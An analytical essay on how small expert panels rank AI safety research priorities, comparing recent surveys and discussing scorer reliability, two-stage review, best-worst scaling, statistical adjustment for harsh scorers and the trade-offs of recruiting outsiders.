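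|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 | 105 research areas | Importance × tractability | 3 to 16 for the 76 ranked areas |
| Gekker and colleagues | 14, plus 7 for effort | 68 security projects | Importance, and a separate cost-effectiveness score | Up to 14 for importance |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | 24 risks | Severity by 2030 | 34 to 163 |
| IST | 111 | Threats and opportunities | Includes choices of the top three threats | Up to 111 |
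| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Conference participants | Research topics | Several rounds of feedback | No scores |

Only the 2025 survey and the security agenda overlap enough to attempt an item-by-item comparison, and few of their items match. The clearest match is confidential computing, which both panels thought valuable but difficult. In the survey it was among the most important areas, with 4.57 out of 5, but scored only 3.43 for tractability. In the security agenda it came fourth for importance and had one of the lowest published scores for cost-effectiveness.

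The other matches require judgement. The agenda's work on tamper-proof hardware for storing model weights resembles the survey's area on weight security. The agenda's project on proving that an AI system cannot take certain actions, such as copying itself elsewhere, could match either the survey's area on formal verification or its area on preventing models from copying themselves elsewhere. The agenda's top priority, a deterrence strategy, has no counterpart in the survey because O'Brien and colleagues excluded policy.

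With either choice for the third match, both panels ranked confidential computing as the most important of the three matched items, followed by weight security and then preventing specific actions. But two random rankings would put three items in the same order one time in six, and all three were already in the agenda's top ten. A rank correlation or top-list overlap for the two full lists would be meaningless.

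The survey of risks and the survey of research can be compared only by theme. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked high among the risks, and evaluations of those dangers ranked high among the research areas. Concentration of power was the fourth most severe risk, but O'Brien and colleagues had to drop research on reducing it because too few people rated that research. Their ranking therefore omits a subject that a much larger panel considered serious.

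### How many people could score

The size of the field limits how large these panels can be. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on other AI safety work, such as governance, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The real numbers may be higher, because the estimate comes from a list of organisations and its author agreed to add some that a reader found missing. The number of people may be higher still, since two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one full-time equivalent.

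The 515 invitations to the 2025 survey therefore nearly equaled the estimated technical workforce, although some went to academics who may not be in that count. If scorers again rated about ten areas each, O'Brien and colleagues would have needed about 510 scorers to get 50 ratings for each of the 105 areas. At the same response rate, they would have had to send nearly 5,000 invitations, or about eight for every full-time equivalent in technical AI safety. Even 15 ratings per area would have required about 150 scorers and 1,500 invitations.

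A small field also makes it harder to keep panels separate. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave feedback on the 2025 survey and co-wrote the 2026 security agenda. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, another organisation in the field, is on the Singapore steering committee and co-wrote the MIT study with many others. If the same people help shape several exercises, agreement between those exercises is weaker evidence that an independent panel would reach the same result.

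## How a small pool of experts can produce a steadier ranking

The 2025 AI safety survey's organisers could have distributed the same total of 546 assessments differently. O'Brien and colleagues told the experts that rating one category of three to seven areas would take about ten minutes, so rating all 20 categories would have taken each person more than three hours. Few experts would agree to that, so a small field has to get more information from partial answers.

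### List length against scorers per idea

The table shows how closely two separate panels' rankings would correlate under three ways of spending the budget, as estimated with the Spearman-Brown formula. The first is the way the survey spent it. All three estimates use a single-scorer reliability of 0.163, which was estimated from the newborn-health exercise.

| Ideas on the list | Scorers per idea | Expected correlation |
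|---|---|---|
| 105 | 546/105, about 5 | 0.815/1.652 = 0.49 |
| 27 | 546/27, about 20 | 3.26/4.10 = 0.80 |
| 18 | 546/18, about 30 | 4.89/5.73 = 0.85 |

Most of the gain comes from the cut to 27 ideas.

The borrowed figure of 0.163 may not hold for AI researchers. Twenty scorers would give a correlation of 0.63 if reliability were 0.08, as for the NIH applications, and 0.90 if it were 0.3, as for the NeurIPS papers. Organisers therefore need to measure reliability themselves, for example by asking 15 experts to score the same 20 ideas in a pilot. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a widely used model that includes the quantities they would need to estimate: how much the items truly differ, how much reviewers differ in strictness, and how much error remains in each review.

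Shortening the list of ideas can make the ranking steadier but the selection worse. Suppose a funder wants five ideas, and the community's opinions of the 105 ideas follow a bell curve. If five experts score each idea on the full list, the top five would on average lie about 1.4 standard deviations above the typical idea in the community's real opinion. If the organisers first cut the list at random, the top five would lie only 1.2 above with 27 ideas and 1.1 with 18. Shortening the list is worthwhile only if the organisers remove mostly weak ideas.

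### Ranking broad categories first

One way to shorten the list is to rank broad categories first, then score individual areas only within the leading ones. With the survey's 20 categories, 15 people could score each one, which uses 300 ratings. The remaining 246 ratings would go to the areas inside the top four categories, about 21 areas with 12 scorers each. The expected correlation among those areas would be about 0.70, compared with 0.49 in the original design.

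The drawback is that experts never consider a strong area in a mediocre category. In the 2025 survey, for example, debate scored far higher than training on feedback from other AI systems, although both belong to the same category. Categories also probably differ less from one another than single areas do, because averaging evens out high and low scores. If only half of the variation between areas lies between categories, the expected correlation for the first stage falls from 0.75 to 0.59.

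Alternatively, every idea can get a quick first score, and more experts can then score the promising or doubtful ones. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes how the foundation does this for its fellowships. In the February 2020 call, two referees scored each of 181 applications and sorted them into "fund", "discuss" and "reject". Panels of 14 to 29 members then scored the 79 in the middle group.

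Conferences have reviewed submissions in two phases since at least 2009, according to *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022). In 2021, for example, ASPLOS first asked authors for a two-page abstract, then invited about 55% to send a full paper.

For research ideas, a first pass with two scorers per idea would use 210 of the 546 ratings, and the other 336 would give the 27 surviving ideas about 12 more scorers each. But the first pass would be very noisy. With a single-scorer reliability of 0.163, an idea two standard deviations above average would have nearly a one in three chance of missing the cut. The second stage is also harder than the formula suggests, because the surviving ideas are more alike. The Swiss data show how large this effect might be. One panel member's score had a reliability of 0.31 to 0.50 for fellowship applications in the middle group, but 0.82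 to 0.85 in a scheme for established researchers where the panels also scored the strongest and weakest proposals. Other differences between the schemes may explain part of the gap.

Organisers who plan a second stage must hold some experts back before they know which ideas will need them. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Near-Optimal Reviewer Splitting in Two-Phase Paper Reviewing and Conference Experiment Design* that finding the best division of reviewers between the stages is computationally intractable in general. On several real conference data sets, however, a random division matched reviewers' expertise to papers nearly as well as the best division made with hindsight. This removes one reason not to try random division, but it doesn't show that random division gives steadier decisions.

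Fresh scorers also reduce the effect of luck. Ideas that survive the first pass do so partly because they happened to get generous scorers, and there is no reason to expect new scorers to be as generous.

### Assigning ideas at random in balanced blocks

O'Brien and colleagues invited roughly equal numbers of experts for each category, but the responses were uneven. In February 2025 they invited 45 more people for the categories with few responses, and still had to drop 29 areas because they had too few ratings. Assigning ideas to scorers removes this problem. In a balanced design, a computer gives each scorer a random block of ideas so that every idea, and every pair of ideas, appears about equally often.

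When the same person scores two ideas, the scores can be compared directly because that person's general generosity cancels out. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, so 53 scorers who each rate ten ideas make 2,385 comparisons. A list of 27 ideas has 351 possible pairs, and about seven people would judge each pair. A list of 105 ideas has 5,460 possible pairs, and nobody would have rated both ideas in roughly two-thirds of them.

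Health researchers already use parts of this approach. In *Global research priorities for social, behavioural and community engagement interventions*, on maternal, newborn and child health, each expert scored a subset of up to 30 priorities that mixed different types of research. Experts from all three health areas also scored a common set of cross-cutting priorities. The cholera exercise described in *Application of the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) methodology* kept its questions in blocks by topic but presented them in random order, so that experts who stopped partway didn't all skip the same topic.

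Random assignment fails if people can't judge the ideas they get. A specialist in hardware security may have nothing useful to say about debate, and will either leave blanks or guess. A compromise is to let scorers rule out the categories they can't judge, then assign them ideas at random from the rest. This still lets specialists avoid other people's subjects, but they can no longer rate only their own.

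With partial blocks, each idea has different scorers, so differences in how generously people score affect the ranking again. If these differences add a quarter to the variance of individual scores, the expected correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.76 with 20 scorers and from 0.49 to 0.44 with five.

### Best-worst scaling on small subsets

Best-worst scaling avoids the problem of some experts scoring more generously than others. *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best-Worst Scaling* (2017) recommends using 1.5 to 2 different sets of four per item, with each item and each pair of items appearing about equally often. A list of 105 ideas would need 158 to 210 sets, which the organisers can divide among the respondents.

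*Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023) used such a design to rank 60 versions of advice to physiotherapists. Each person answered one of 15 blocks of seven sets, assigned at random. The original plan was 15 sets each, but a pilot with seven physiotherapists showed that this was too demanding. Of the 443 people who opened the survey, 215 finished, so each version appeared about 100 times. The sets still covered at most 630 of the 1,770 possible pairs, and the rest could be compared only through other versions. If 53 AI researchers each answered seven sets, each of 27 ideas would appear about 55 times, or each of 105 ideas about 14 times.

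The best direct test of best-worst scaling against rating scales comes from language research. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked paid workers to judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. They collected the same total number of answers by each method, split the answers at random into halves, and compared the rankings from the two halves. With ten answers per term in each half, the rankings correlated at 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only three answers per term to reach 0.95. It helped most with phrases that are awkward to rate. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

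Best-worst scaling saves less effort than it appears to, because each answer involves reading four terms. Three answers per term therefore mean 12 readings, compared with ten for the ratings. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as putting items into categories. If that holds for each answer, three best-worst answers per term would take about a third more time than ten ratings. Han and colleagues considered the method too expensive for large tasks and recommended a simple slider, which agreed with customers' own star ratings as closely as a seven-point scale did (0.88 for both).

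People also agree much more about words than about research priorities. Ten ratings per term gave a correlation of 0.95, which implies a single-scorer reliability of about 0.66, four times the newborn-health figure. Nobody has shown that the advantage is as large when experts disagree as much as they did on newborn health.

*Feasibility of a best–worst scaling exercise to set priorities for autism research* (Davis, Howard and colleagues, 2022) is closer to priority setting. Its 219 respondents, mostly relatives of autistic people, professionals and researchers, judged nine features that a research project might have, such as how many children it would help. They ranked the features once by best-worst scaling and once by distributing stars, and the two rankings correlated at 0.70. The different groups agreed more under best-worst scaling, and respondents skipped 10% of its items compared with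 26% of the star items. They also found best-worst scaling easier to understand but disliked being forced to choose.

Davis and colleagues then calculated the value of 17 possible research investments from each one's features. This is another way to reduce the number of ratings needed, since respondents judge a few features instead of a long list. But someone has to decide which features each investment has, and that decision may determine much of the ranking.

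Forced choice has two more drawbacks for a specialised field. A random set of four may include ideas that respondents don't understand, and they can't leave those blank. The scores are purely relative, so a funder can't tell whether the top idea is worth paying for or just the best of a poor list.

### Adjusting for harsh scorers

Statistical models can remove some of the differences in generosity after the scores are in. The simplest model treats each score as a sum:

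score = value of the idea + generosity of the scorer + random error

Suppose scorer A gives three ideas 4, 5 and 3, and scorer B, who is one point harsher, gives them 3, 4 and 2. If only B rated a fourth idea and gave it 4, the model raises that to 4.5, halfway between the two scorers' standards. With many scorers, a computer finds the value of each idea and the generosity of each scorer that best fit all the scores.

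This works only if overlapping ratings connect the scorers. If some scorers rate only security and the rest rate only theory, low scores for theory could come from harsh scorers or weak ideas, and no calculation can show which. Balanced blocks provide this overlap. In the 2025 survey, the overlap depended on people who happened to choose more than one category.

MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, tested adjusting scores for each assessor's generosity. They simulated 3,000 items and 15 assessors whose generosity varied as much as the items' true values. With two assessors per item, plain averages missed the true value by about 10 points out of 100. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with plain averages, but two or three with adjusted scores. Giving more weight to scores that assessors said they were confident in reduced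 the error by about another point.

Their second test went less well. It used lightly altered data from a university competition in which 11 assessors scored 43 proposals, with two scores for each, and the top ten won grants. The adjusted top ten shared six proposals with the top ten by plain average, and the version with confidence weights shared only five. The model had to estimate 53 unknowns (43 values and 10 independent generosities) from 86 scores, and a statistical comparison of the methods could not show which fit the data best. An adjustment model can't make up for a survey that collects only two scores per idea, and MacKay and colleagues concluded that the competition needed a better design.

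Adjusting for differences in strictness helps little when every panel member scores nearly every proposal. Heyard and colleagues simulated ten panel members and 50 proposals, with some scores missing. Their model, which includes this adjustment, reduced the average squared error in rank by 14%, from 4.31 to 3.72. The typical error fell from 2.1 places to 1.9.

### Pulling thinly rated ideas towards the average

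The same family of models pulls extreme averages towards the overall average, most strongly for ideas with few ratings. The weight on an idea's own average is the Spearman-Brown reliability for its number of scorers. The table shows this adjustment for three importance averages in the 2025 survey, where the average over all 76 ranked areas was 3.82.

| Area | Ratings | Published average | Weight | Adjusted average |
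|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge | 3 | 5.00 | 0.37 | 4.26 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 0.64 | 4.36 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 16 | 4.38 | 0.76 | 4.24 |

After the adjustment, the perfect score from three people no longer ranks above a slightly lower score from nine. The exact figures depend on the borrowed reliability, and a higher reliability would mean less adjustment.

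The adjustment puts specialised subjects at a disadvantage. If only three people in the world understand a topic and all three are right that it is vital, the model will still discount their high scores as partly luck. The adjustment doesn't change the order when every idea has the same number of scorers, so it matters most for surveys in which some ideas had more scorers than others.

### When the panel is most of the field

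The usual formula for sampling error assumes that the panel is a tiny part of a large population. In a small field it may be a large part, and the error is smaller because fewer opinions are missing. The finite-population correction multiplies the error by

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of qualified people and n is the number who answer. If 40 of only 100 answer, the factor is √(60/99), or 0.78, so the error falls by about 22%. Those 40 people are as informative as 66 drawn from a very large field. If the whole field would split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the typical error falls from 0.079 to 0.062.

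The correction reduces the error for the 2025 survey as a whole by only about 4%, because the survey had 53 scorers and about 600 people work in technical AI safety. It could matter more in a narrow specialism. If five of the 12 people who know a subject rate it, the error falls by 20%.

The correction applies only if the ranking is meant to describe what the present pool thinks. A funder who wants to know what the next group of experts would say should treat the present pool as a sample too, and leave the correction out. The correction also doesn't account for people changing their own answers. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad's workers rated the same term twice, they changed their answer 37% of the time, so even a survey of the whole pool would give slightly different results on another day.

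The experts who answer must also resemble those who don't. If 40 of 100 experts answer, and they score an idea 0.10 higher on average than the other 60 would have, non-response raises the idea's average score by 0.06, which is as large as the sampling error that remains after the correction.

Experts in a small field may also share a bias, perhaps because they trained together, read the same papers and depended on the same few funders. A census of them would then reproduce that bias almost perfectly, and its tiny margin of error would make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

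### Deciding when to stop, and testing the result

*Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* suggests resampling the answers as they arrive, to decide whether to stop recruiting or to look for different kinds of people. Organisers could bootstrap the responses after every ten new scorers and stop recruiting once, say, eight of the top ten ideas remain in the top ten in most samples. They should set this rule before the first response and stop only when the panel meets it twice in a row, because frequent checks make it more likely that the panel will meet it by chance.

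A flat curve can mislead if the early respondents are alike, so the rule should be applied to each important group separately. In one of the Delphi surveys that Manyara and colleagues resampled, samples of 40 methodologists reproduced 82% of the item medians, while even samples of 100 researchers reproduced only 77%. These samples were drawn from only 53 methodologists and 34 researchers, so the larger samples of researchers included many people more than once.

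Bootstrap samples are drawn from the same panel they are compared with, which inflates their agreement, so splitting the panel randomly in half is a better test. If halves with ten scorers per idea correlate at 0.66, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.80 between two full panels with 20 scorers per idea. A short list of ideas makes the ranking steadier, but it also makes that steadiness harder to measure. With only 27 ideas, a single split that gives 0.66 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

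Neither test can detect a bias that all the scorers share. For that, organisers need a second panel from adjacent fields, such as computer security, statistics or the safety of other hazardous technologies. They then have to adjust the correlation between the two panels' rankings for the noise in each. If both panels have an expected reliability of 0.80 and their rankings correlate at 0.56, the two communities' underlying opinions correlate at about 0.56/0.80, or 0.70. A second panel of this size would double the cost.

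Funders rarely pay for such duplicates. Heyard and colleagues cite one case in which two panels for the Academy of Finland assessed the same grant proposals. The kappa for agreement was only 0.23, both for the panels' scores after discussion and for the external reviewers' averages.

Publishing the anonymised scores costs much less and lets others run these tests. Yoshida and colleagues could run their simulation only because the newborn-health exercise had released its raw data, and Heyard and colleagues released both data and code. O'Brien and colleagues report averages and counts, which don't show whether the same three people rated several of the top areas. In a small field, though, a person's job and choice of topics may identify them. Organisers can leave out personal details, or alter the data while keeping its statistical properties, as MacKay and colleagues did.

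### Wider recruitment or deeper expertise

A panel can get more scorers by recruiting outside the field, but how much this helps depends on how closely outsiders' opinions match specialists'. The table shows how well the average of both groups' scores would correlate with the opinion of the whole specialist community, assuming that outsiders' individual scores are as noisy as specialists' and that the two communities' ideas vary equally.

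| Correlation between the two communities' opinions | 5 specialists and 15 outsiders | 20 specialists and 20 outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| No outsiders added | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

With five specialists per idea, adding outsiders helps if their opinions correlate with the specialists' at 0.7 or more. With 20 specialists, it helps only if the outsiders' opinions are very close to the specialists'. The case for adding outsiders is weaker still if they answer less consistently because they know less.

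This calculation assumes the specialists' opinion is the right target, which advocates of wider recruitment dispute. If specialists in the field share a bias, a ranking that departs from their opinion may be better. In the 2025 survey, 84% of those who described their background gave machine learning or computer science as their main expertise, and 7% gave public policy. Rudd and Fleishman add that people who had no part in drawing up a list can identify missing questions and make the exercise more legitimate.

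Those who favour expertise can reply that outsiders are biased too, often towards whatever is in the news, and that judging whether $10 million would advance a technical subject takes detailed knowledge. It may take different panels to judge importance and tractability. For example, someone who works on biological weapons policy can judge how much harm a better test for dangerous AI abilities might prevent, but perhaps not whether anyone can build such a test.

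Weighting scores by the scorers' confidence lets a panel include outsiders without counting them equally with specialists. MacKay and colleagues' conversion gave a high-confidence score about nine times the weight of a low-confidence one. This can give overconfident people more influence, and MacKay and colleagues suggest that the confidence ratings may need calibrating as well. Publishing separate rankings for specialists and outsiders avoids choosing a weight, provided each group has enough scorers for its own ranking to be steady.
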